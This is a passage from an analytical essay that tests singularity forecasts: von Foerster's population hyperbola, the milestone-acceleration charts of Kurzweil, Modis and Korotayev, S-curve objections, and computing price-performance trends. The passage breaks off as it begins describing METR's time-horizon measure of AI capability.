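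As the last row of the table shows, a plain exponential with a rate chosen in hindsight matches the population in 1975 and 1990 better than the hyperbola does. For 2025, the exponential gives 10 billion people and the hyperbola 96 billion. Because an exponential would have done just as well in the earlier years, the hyperbola's success then was poor evidence that the population was approaching infinity.

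### The fall in fertility

The hyperbola had to fail well before 2026, because it predicted that the world's population would grow by more than 5% a year after 2007. Countries with very high fertility have had about 50 births a year per 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population would grow by only about 5% a year even if nobody died.

The forecast failed before 2026 because people had fewer children. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, fertility in developed countries was too low to replace the parents' generation, and birth rates were falling faster in the developing world. The population had taken about 125 years to grow from one billion to two, and then 50 years to reach four. On that pattern, the next doubling would have taken about 25 years, but it took 47. MacEachern puts today's global birth rate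 at slightly less than half the 1960 level.

Von Foerster and his co-authors correctly expected technology to keep feeding a growing population. But as Cohen told Gibbs, they missed "the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Their model didn't separate two effects of progress. Better medicine and farming raised population growth by keeping more children alive, but richer and better-educated parents with access to contraception also wanted smaller families. For most of history the first effect was much stronger, and no one could have predicted from a curve fitted to total population that this would change.

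One of von Foerster's readers made a better prediction than he did. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian MacEachern describes a letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent von Foerster in November 1960. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

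The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, which the paper predicted would be extraordinarily difficult. It mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, mostly through parents' own decisions, although some governments, above all China's, used force. The population is still growing because people live longer and because earlier, larger generations are still having children.

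Yakovenko could safely assume that the population curve would miss its singularity, but it is harder to say what curve should replace the hyperbola. He replaces the infinity with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The population has probably already passed 8.23 billion (the World Bank series he uses runs slightly below the United Nations figures), and the United Nations projects growth to more than 10 billion in the 2080s.

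### Warning, joke or forecast

Some of von Foerster's defenders say he never meant the forecast literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a danger. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia".

Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, goes further in his reply to Birchenall, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He argues that the paper's larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. On this reading, von Foerster expected the population to depart from the curve.

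MacEachern is less sure. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and remained a showman. He defended the paper in *Science* against its critics, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that it was a joke. His archive doesn't settle what he intended.

There is good evidence that the forecast was meant as a warning. Rocha's stronger reading fits the paper less well. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that people would have to build the control mechanism deliberately, and that this would get harder as the gap between births and deaths widened. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations, and nowhere suggests that birth rates would soon fall without a campaign. A conditional forecast is still correct if its condition fails, but it is useful only if the condition was reasonably likely to hold. The condition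 in this forecast stopped holding within a decade of publication.

### Quantities other than population

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns doesn't cover population, and its curves never reach infinity, so the population forecast isn't a counterexample to it. The forecast is more direct evidence against predicting a date from the point where a curve becomes vertical, as some forecasters do with plots of historical milestones that give nearly the same year.

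The forecast failed because parents lost interest in large families, and that reason doesn't transfer easily to computing either. Most parents have nothing to gain from faster growth of the world's population, but companies that make computers have a reason to keep their trend going because they earn money by making better ones. They may run out of customers or cheap improvements, but they are unlikely to lose interest as parents did.

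The mathematics of the feedback also applies to AI. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produced more technology and technology supported more people, until slower population growth broke it. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. If so, the slowdown in the 1960s shows that the loop was vulnerable because it depended on human reproduction, and is only weak evidence about a loop that doesn't.

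A restored loop might also follow its hyperbola for longer. Yakovenko suggests that the population had to leave the curve once the time left before the singularity was comparable to a human lifespan, because societies can't renew themselves much faster than their members do. For machines the limit might be the time it takes to build new hardware, so the curve could hold until shortly before its singularity. Forecasts would then stay accurate for longer than von Foerster's did, but forecasters would still have no data on what happens when the limit takes effect.

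## Plots of accelerating milestones and the S-curve objection

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil prints a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a major event, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, list two versions, one with logarithmic scales on both axes and one with a linear time axis. In the first, the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. Kurzweil infers that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process, and that the gaps between events will keep shrinking.

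Another version of the chart uses a list compiled by Theodore Modis, the physicist who reads the singularity as an inflexion point. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis says he collected 302 events from about fifteen timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He sorted them into time buckets that widen geometrically towards the past, and merged each cluster into one "canonical milestone". This left 28 milestones, and the last, which he dates to 1995, is the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis admits that the data have weaknesses. Boyer's list came without dates, so he supplied them, and another list consisted of his own guesses.

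### From a straight line to a date

In 2005, a blogger at The Washington Monthly extended the straight line on Kurzweil's plot and found that the Singularity should already be "right on our doorstep". Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, and he later emailed Kelly the same reply. He is right, but this also means the line can't be used to date the Singularity, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present runs from ten years ago to one year ago to a tenth of a year ago and never reaches today.

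On the version with an ordinary time axis, an exponential would be a straight line. The points instead stay nearly level for billions of years and then plunge at the right-hand edge. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, recognised this as a hyperbola. He took Modis's milestones without the Big Bang, which Kurzweil had dropped, and turned each gap into a rate $y$, the number of milestones per year. The best fit was

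$$y = \frac{2.054}{(2029 - t)^{1.003}}.$$

Each gap is therefore slightly less than half the time left before 2029, and infinitely many milestones have to fit in before that date. Korotayev also fitted a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. This gave almost the same equation, with a singularity in 2027. Both dates are very close to the one von Foerster and his colleagues calculated for population.

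Korotayev takes the singularity date as a sign of an inflexion point, after which global development slows down in the long term, and doesn't expect infinitely many milestones. Taken literally, his equation implies four more milestones on the scale of the internet by now, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. His main evidence for a slowdown is that population growth stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before that curve's finite-time singularity. The analogy is reasonable, but his predicted slowdown comes from it and not from the fitted equation, which contains nothing that could cause one.

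The date is also much less certain than the fit suggests. If we move the finite-time singularity from 2029 to 2000, the gap the equation predicts after the invention of agriculture changes by less than 0.3%, but the gap after 1950 changes by 37%. So the date depends on the last few events, and the billions of years of earlier data barely constrain it. Panov's own method had put the singularity in 2004.

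### Milestones and population

Korotayev argues that the similar curves for milestones and population describe two aspects of one process. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, call this a mistake. They model both as growth in which existing things combine into new ones. For the number of milestones $M$, they allow combinations of any size and get

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \nu e^{\beta M},$$

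where $\nu$ and $\beta$ are constants. This is the equation Moravec used for knowledge produced by computers. The rate of milestones then follows a hyperbola, but their number rises much more slowly. For population $N$, they allow only pairs, so that $dN/dt$ is proportional to $N^2$ and the number of people itself follows the hyperbola.

One process could still produce both curves, even though their equations differ. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that, during human history, population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. If each milestone multiplies population by a fixed factor, $N$ is an exponential function of $M$, and substituting that function into the population equation gives the milestone equation. But this link requires a human population, and most of the milestone curve covers the time before humans existed.

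Bellina and colleagues also refitted the dates and put the singularity at 2058 for Modis's list, give or take 18 years, and at 2016 for Panov's, give or take three. The 2058 date is 20 years too late because Modis counts his milestones back from 2000, while Bellina and colleagues count them back from 2020, which puts the arrival of the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the date to 2038, with a margin of error that includes Korotayev's 2029.

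They argue that real events happen one at a time, and that a model that moves in steps never becomes infinite at a finite date. To illustrate this, they forecast a milestone beyond their own finite-time singularity. Yet in that calculation each gap is about two-thirds of the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, like the shrinking doublings in Hutter's example. With the corrected dates, infinitely many milestones would still occur by about 2083.

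### Hindsight and memory

The apparent acceleration may also come from the people who make the lists. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) lists great events separated by intervals that keep halving and converge on about 2040. He cautions readers against trusting the list too much, since he was born in 1963 and would like to witness the convergence. He points out that the historians Kurzweil draws on are all contemporary too. A historian in 1525 might have noted Western printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

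Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past, so that the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets about as much room as the period from two to four. If so, anyone at any time will compile a list of milestones that accelerates towards their own day. Hutter cites Schmidhuber in warning about data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

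The chart's design makes this bias hard to see. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If the compiler also picks a similar number of events from each power of ten, the points will run roughly parallel to the diagonal. The axes alone don't produce this slope, since evenly spaced events would give a level line. Modis's widening buckets push his milestones towards this pattern because they merge old events that would count separately if they were recent.

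Korotayev emphasizes that his equation explains 99.9% of the variation. But the rates span about eight powers of ten, so the equation would still explain more than 98% of the variation on a logarithmic scale even if the points typically missed the line by a factor of two.

Korotayev had similar doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, until he found that their two independent lists gave nearly the same curve. This is evidence against the curve being a product of one compiler's taste, but it doesn't resolve Schmidhuber's objection, because both men were looking back from about 2000.

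Modis had raised the memory objection himself, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he replies that people are likely to remember the greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for people to have forgotten any. But six events are very few to base a forecast on, and Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 was using a period that was even more recent for him.

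Milestone lists made in 1800 or 1900 would provide a better test. If the acceleration appears only because people remember recent events better, the milestones should converge on a date soon after each list was written, but if history did accelerate, they should converge on our century. Korotayev mentions an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams in 1909. Adams got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another, so his results fit both explanations.

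### Modis's S-curve objection

Even if the acceleration is real, Modis doesn't think it can last. He argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, and that every exponential eventually turns out to be the early part of one. To estimate how much growth is left, he defines Kurzweil's "knee" as the moment when growth begins to affect society very seriously, since an exponential has no actual knee. For American oil production, he puts this in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport and cumulative production was at 7% of its eventual ceiling. Using Moore's law and world population as further examples, he places the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room to grow by a factor of about 7 to 14, or roughly ten, after the knee.

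This would be a severe limit, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 14 in less than eight years. However, Modis can't say what share of the ceiling the knee represents without knowing the ceiling. For Moore's law, he assumed a ceiling by forcing his curve to level off by the late 2020s. His factor of ten therefore describes a few curves whose ceilings he thought he knew, and a forecaster can't use it to estimate how close an unknown ceiling is.

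The early data can't tell her either. For a logistic curve $X$ with ceiling $M$, and the exponential $E$ that it follows at first,

$$\frac{X}{E} = 1 - \frac{X}{M}.$$

The curve's percentage shortfall below the exponential is exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached:

| Share of ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall below the exponential | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
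| Delay, if the quantity first doubles every two years | 11 days | 3.6 months | 10 months | 2 years |
| Final level compared with today's | 100 times | 10 times | 4 times | 2 times |

At a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity is less than four months behind the exponential. The difference is even harder to see in practice, because a forecaster fits the exponential to the same data, so the fitted curve already reflects some of the shortfall. Modis found that an exponential matched American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. By 1951, production had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

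Fitting an S-curve doesn't reliably reveal the ceiling either. Modis fitted one to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it flattens out below 10 billion. When he used data since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He also wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online. But his curve for AIDS, fitted to American data up to 1988, correctly predicted that the disease would level off at a little over 2% of all deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic.

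### Two forecasts for the next milestone

Modis applied both kinds of curve to his milestones. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then simply one divided by the gap. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that the exponential and logistic fits describe the past about equally well, except for the most recent point, where the exponential is too high. Their forecasts are very different:

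| Next milestones after 1995 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic fit | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

(The exponential here runs along the milestone numbers. In calendar time it is a hyperbola, with a finite-time singularity in about 2022.)

Modis counted no new milestones up to 2021 and concluded that the logistic curve was right. The exponential forecast looks bad unless five events in those twelve years were as important as the internet. But he later decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast and 14 years after the exponential one. He then fitted a new logistic curve to human history alone, using 128 events, including 25 that came from ChatGPT and that he checked and edited. This curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. Modis sees the new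 result as support for the old one, though the old forecast missed by a decade. He also still decides what counts as a milestone, and a forecaster who added the smartphone or gene editing would get a different answer.

### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns already allows for each method reaching its limits. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the exponential as a chain of S-curves and says the pressure to find a new technology increases as the old one nears its limits. Modis mostly offers evidence that one technology is levelling off, which doesn't refute Kurzweil.

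Modis answers that a chain of S-curves has a ceiling too. In his model, small S-curves add up to a large one, and the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one. After that, technologies replace one another more quickly, but each adds less than the one before. In 2012 he judged that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted, because the versions after XP were lasting about half as long as XP.

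Faster replacement therefore fits both views, since Kurzweil takes it as acceleration and Modis takes it as a sign that the end is near. It would help to know how much each technology added before the next one took over. If new methods arrive sooner but add less than their predecessors, the chain is probably past its midpoint. If each adds several times as much as the last, any ceiling is still some way off, although a chain at 1% of its ceiling would look just like one with no ceiling. These gains can't be compared across historical milestones, because nobody has a unit for how much the printing press added. In computing, they can be measured in calculations per dollar.

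## Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence that information technologies improve exponentially is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 has bought, after inflation, since the 1890 US census. In 2001 he plotted 49 machines on it, including the electromechanical tabulator from that census and the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election victory. The chart spans five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits (Kurzweil, 2002, *The future of accelerating intelligence*).

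Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Kurzweil's measure, computing power per dollar, suits a long comparison better because buyers pay for computation rather than transistors, and because it also applies to relays and vacuum tubes.

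### From a bending line to a straight one

On a logarithmic axis, the 49 points curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential,

$$C(t) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(t-1900)/100} \,-\, 11},$$

where $C$ is calculations per second for $1,000 and $t$ is the calendar year. The formula gives these values:

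| Year | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 2045 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 0.00001 | 1.2 | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{57}$ |
| Doubling time | 4.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 11 months | 8 months | 4 months |

From this curve he predicted that $1,000 would buy the power of one human brain in about 2023 and the power of all human brains in about 2049. He put the power of one human brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second.

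Later versions of the chart look straighter. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has updated it several times. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), his seven newest points are all graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, after 30 years of general-purpose chips. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), he adds chips designed for AI and reports a total improvement of $10^{21}$. That is about 70 doublings, or one every 22 months on average. (The point at the top right is a prediction for 2026.)

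Kurzweil's 2024 version starts in 1939, and he now calls the trend "a roughly straight line". He says that price-performance doubles about every 16 months, and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2001 formula, a double exponential, gives a 220,000-fold improvement over the same period. So by his own figures, growth remained rapid, but the improvement was about a twentieth of what the formula gives.

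That difference matters a lot over long periods. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil says that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". A billionfold improvement takes 30 doublings, or 40 years at 16 months per doubling.

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) still defends the upward bend. It adds an AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart, judges the card to be on trend and predicts roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, where a plain exponential gives about tenfold. But the card falls short of Kurzweil's published formula by a factor of more than 100, a gap of only one tick on the axis of Jurvetson's chart. A former chip designer replied to the post that the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next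 took nine and the most recent took 11, which suggests that growth has slowed.

### Record machines and ordinary ones

Jurvetson's chart and Kurzweil's 2024 version show only the best price-performance of each period. Jurvetson mentions thousands of machines below his line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. Plotting only the best machines raises the whole line, but it changes the slope only if the gap between the best machine and the typical one changes. That gap will tend to widen as manufacturers release more models, since the best of 1,000 machines usually beats the average by more than the best of ten does. If it does widen, the chart overstates the improvement ordinary buyers saw. Records also never get worse, so the chart would not show a period in which most computers became more expensive.

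A personal computer from the 1990s could run almost any program at roughly its rated speed, but an AI chip reaches its rated speed only on a few operations with low-precision numbers. Part of the recent growth in computing power per dollar therefore comes from measuring speed on a narrower range of calculations.

The economist William Nordhaus built a broader series. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated what each charged its owner for a standard amount of work, including running costs. He used all of them rather than the record-holders, and summarised each period by its median. A regression on the prices gives these halving times for the cost of computing:

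| Period | Before 1945 | 1945–55 | 1955–65 | 1965–75 | 1975–85 | 1985–95 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | no clear trend | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus confirms that computing became cheaper very quickly after the war, but he doesn't find the steady acceleration that Kurzweil describes. Computing power per dollar grew slowly until a sharp break around 1944, then very fast, then more slowly for two decades, and then faster than ever. Their estimates differ most for 1900 to 1940, when Kurzweil's formula implies a 6,000-fold improvement and Nordhaus finds well under a doubling. Running costs might explain some of this difference, since an adding machine needed a clerk to operate it. Nordhaus warns of large errors in his early data, but the estimates he compared differ by at most a factor of three.

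Even these two series share some data. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, Kurzweil's list of sources for the chart, includes Moravec's computer data. Much of an earlier version of Nordhaus's work also uses Moravec's data, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. The agreement between the two series about the post-war decades is therefore less impressive than if Kurzweil and Nordhaus had each gathered their own data.

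Jurvetson also concludes from the chart, in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), that depressions, recessions and two world wars had no meaningful effect on the trend. This is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus, who finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

### Where 2045 comes from

The 2001 curve gives 2049 for the year in which $1,000 matches all human brains. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity comes from a different calculation in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it step by step. Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, or a billion purchases of $1,000 each. Multiplying gives the new computing power that the world adds each year:

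| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| New capacity per year, for $1 trillion | $10^{26}$ | $10^{35}$ |
| Compared with all human brains, at $10^{26}$ | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil puts the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects the computing power produced in a year to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. He doesn't put it in the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

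AI Impacts sees no clear reason to set the threshold for the Singularity at a billion times the equivalent of all human brains. If machines equal to all of humanity arrive every year in the early 2030s, it is unclear why that wouldn't already transform society, so a billion makes more sense as an upper bound. The number seems to be a by-product of the units. Once $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains, $1 trillion buys a billion times as much. A threshold equal to all human brains would have put the Singularity more than a decade earlier.

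The calculation also requires price-performance to rise very quickly. Going from $10^{17}$ in 2032 to $10^{26}$ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. The upper end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s would mean $10^{20}$ for $1,000. Even from there, price-performance would have to double every eight months, twice as fast as he now says it does.

AI Impacts also found smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares the human brains alive at one time with the hardware made in one year, when he should use all the hardware in operation. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also lists advantages of machines, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at peak capacity, without showing that they outweigh the advantages of brains.

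The gap in his argument about software is more serious. Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough, and expects brain research to supply the software because scanning resolution and databases of brain scans double every year. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this into a date, so he gives no reason to think the software will be ready when the hardware is. Developers have since made most of their progress by training networks on large amounts of data, which needs far less knowledge of the brain than he expected. This makes his timetable more plausible, but for a reason his calculation doesn't include.

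### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. Transistors have kept improving since then, but more slowly. In his 2026 lecture slides at Stanford, John Hennessy describes a "Post Moore's Law Era" and expects chips to fall further behind the old rate, especially memory chips. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, even after allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s.

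The best recent data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles, so manufacturers can't raise their measured performance merely by switching to shorter numbers. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months corresponds to 68% a year, just above that interval.

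Average price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The record for a single chip followed a different pattern. Google's TPU v6e, which has the best price-performance in the data, went on sale in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025, while the average more than doubled.

Total quarterly spending rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while the computing power each dollar bought rose only 2.5-fold. Together these increased the computing power sold per quarter 40-fold, doubling it every six months. Even if price-performance had not improved at all, that amount would have doubled about every eight months. Someone who looked only at total computing power could therefore easily miss a complete halt in the trend that Kurzweil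 plots.

The total even appears to be on schedule for Kurzweil's date in the early 2030s. At this growth rate, the industry would add $10^{26}$ 8-bit operations per second of new capacity a year by about the end of 2031. But annual spending on AI chips would then be about $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the world's present output, whereas Kurzweil assumed $1 trillion. Rising spending can mask slow progress in computing power per dollar for a few years, but the size of the economy will limit spending long before 2045.

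Memory has improved more slowly than processing. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years, but their memory capacity and the rate at which they move data in and out of it double only about every four years. Charts of operations per dollar don't show this lag, even though a chip runs below its rated speed when it has to wait for data.

### An AI chip on Kurzweil's line

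Epoch AI prices Nvidia's H100 at $26,000 in 2025. The chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or $7.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second for every $1,000. The forum post on super-exponential growth lists twice as many operations for the chip, but that figure assumes a shortcut for networks that contain many zeros.

The H100 is no longer the main chip on the market. At the end of 2025, buyers spent most on Nvidia's GB300, which offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar in Epoch AI's measure. The table compares these chips and the TPU v6e with Kurzweil's 2001 line, which stands at $5 \times 10^{16}$ in 2025. It converts the GB300's performance into the equivalent number of 8-bit operations:

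| Chip | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from the 2025 line | Year in which the line passes this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $7.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 660-fold | 2016 |
| GB300 | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 280-fold | 2017 |
| TPU v6e | $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 110-fold | 2018 |

So the GB300 is about eight years behind the line. Correcting for inflation since 2000 would nearly double the chips' figures and gain them about a year. The comparison otherwise favors Kurzweil, because it uses peak speeds, leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, and prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An 8-bit operation also takes much less work than a calculation on the 32-bit numbers common in 2001. But Kurzweil said his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple operations of neural networks, which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones,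 so low precision seems a fair choice.

A forecaster in 2001 who predicted today's prices to within eight years would have done well, but the delay will grow if the line keeps steepening and the improvement in chips doesn't speed up. Price-performance must double 39 times from the GB300 to reach $10^{26}$ operations per second for $1,000. That would happen in about 2078 at Kurzweil's 16 months per doubling, and in about 2093 at Epoch AI's recent rate. Reaching it by 2045, as he predicts, would therefore require an acceleration that neither his own recent figures nor Epoch AI's show.

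### The claim that a new technology takes over

Kurzweil expects growth to continue after Moore's law ends because a new technology replaced each earlier one. People who knew the limits of relays or vacuum tubes could have wrongly predicted an end to progress, so the physical limit of one kind of device is weak evidence about the limit of computing.

The record is weaker evidence of how soon a successor will arrive or how good it will be. Four successions are a small sample, and the sample includes only technologies that worked. Progress also slowed from 1965 to 1985, when integrated circuits and then microprocessors were replacing separate transistors, and Nordhaus could not explain why.

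Kurzweil also named three-dimensional chips as the next successor. He thought it obvious that they would arrive in the 2010s, perhaps with circuits made from carbon nanotubes. Instead, GPUs and then specialised AI chips took over, and both are still silicon integrated circuits. Hennessy's slides list high-density stacking as a future technology, with unsolved problems of cooling, connections and manufacturing yield. According to one reply to the forum post, stacking transistors also doesn't make them more efficient, so most of a thick chip would have to stay switched off.

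Several of the gains that have kept computing power per dollar rising can't continue for long. Designers who have gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones can halve the length only twice more. Nvidia could make computing suddenly cheaper by cutting its large profit margin, but only once. New architectures may provide further gains, and Jurvetson expects some from analog chips that compute inside their memory, but such gains would have to keep coming for many decades to sustain the trend.

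Physics sets limits for any successor. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A machine that performs $10^{26}$ operations per second and erases one bit in each needs at least 290 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a $1,000 machine running at that power would use $1,000 of electricity in about a day and a half. With the safety margin against thermal noise that the same reply considers realistic, it would need about 41 megawatts. Reversible computing, which Kurzweil discusses in his 2005 book, could get around this limit by not erasing information, but it requires more operations and more space for the same result.

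A second limit applies even to reversible machines. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy $E$ can pass through at most $4E/h$ distinct states per second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as usable energy, it could perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys passes that figure in about 2090, and by 2099 it would require a perfect computer weighing about 6,000 tonnes. A steady doubling every 16 months wouldn't reach the one-kilogram limit until late in the next century, so the limit is a much bigger problem for the double exponential than for the plain one.

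None of this settles how fast price-performance would grow after a singularity. Kurzweil's equations do give an answer, but it depends on an odd assumption. He supposes that computing power $V$ is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computation that people buy, which is $V$ times the spending $N$. Therefore

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = cNV,$$

with $c$ a constant. If spending is constant, $V$ grows exponentially, and if spending grows exponentially, $V$ follows a double exponential. Human researchers don't appear anywhere in the equation. The computers produce the new knowledge from the start, in 1900 as much as in 2050, so nothing changes when machines take over the research, and the curve passes smoothly through the Singularity because Kurzweil has left out the event that might bend it.

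The equation also makes the growth rate proportional to spending. Spending on AI chips has risen 16-fold in under three years, but the rate at which their price-performance improves has not risen nearly as much. Those chips are only part of spending on computing, and research takes time to produce results, but progress clearly depends on spending much less than the equation implies. Jurvetson's view that the economy does not affect the trend would be a better reason to expect the same doubling time after a singularity. If research effort made no difference to the pace of progress, a billion tireless machine researchers would not change it. But few people who expect a singularity could accept that, since they expect it to come from machines doing more and better research. If research effort does matter, the chart is open to Moravec's objection that a record of progress at a human pace becomes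 obsolete once machines do the research.

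## AI capability as AI begins to do AI research

AI is the first place to look for a change in the growth law as machines take over research, because AI developers have already handed much of their own coding to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps the best-known record of AI's progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

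### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits the curve

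$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people a time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. (This is a logistic curve too, but it relates success to task length and implies nothing about progress levelling off.)

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds at a third, always fails at another third and gets mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human testers start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task takes a new hire two hours and often takes someone who knows the project much less.

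A model that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, even though its abilities would be finite. Like Hutter's chess scale, the time horizon can rise steeply while the model improves only a little, so an upward bend in the time-horizon trend would not be enough to show that AI research had sped up.

### When the rate rose

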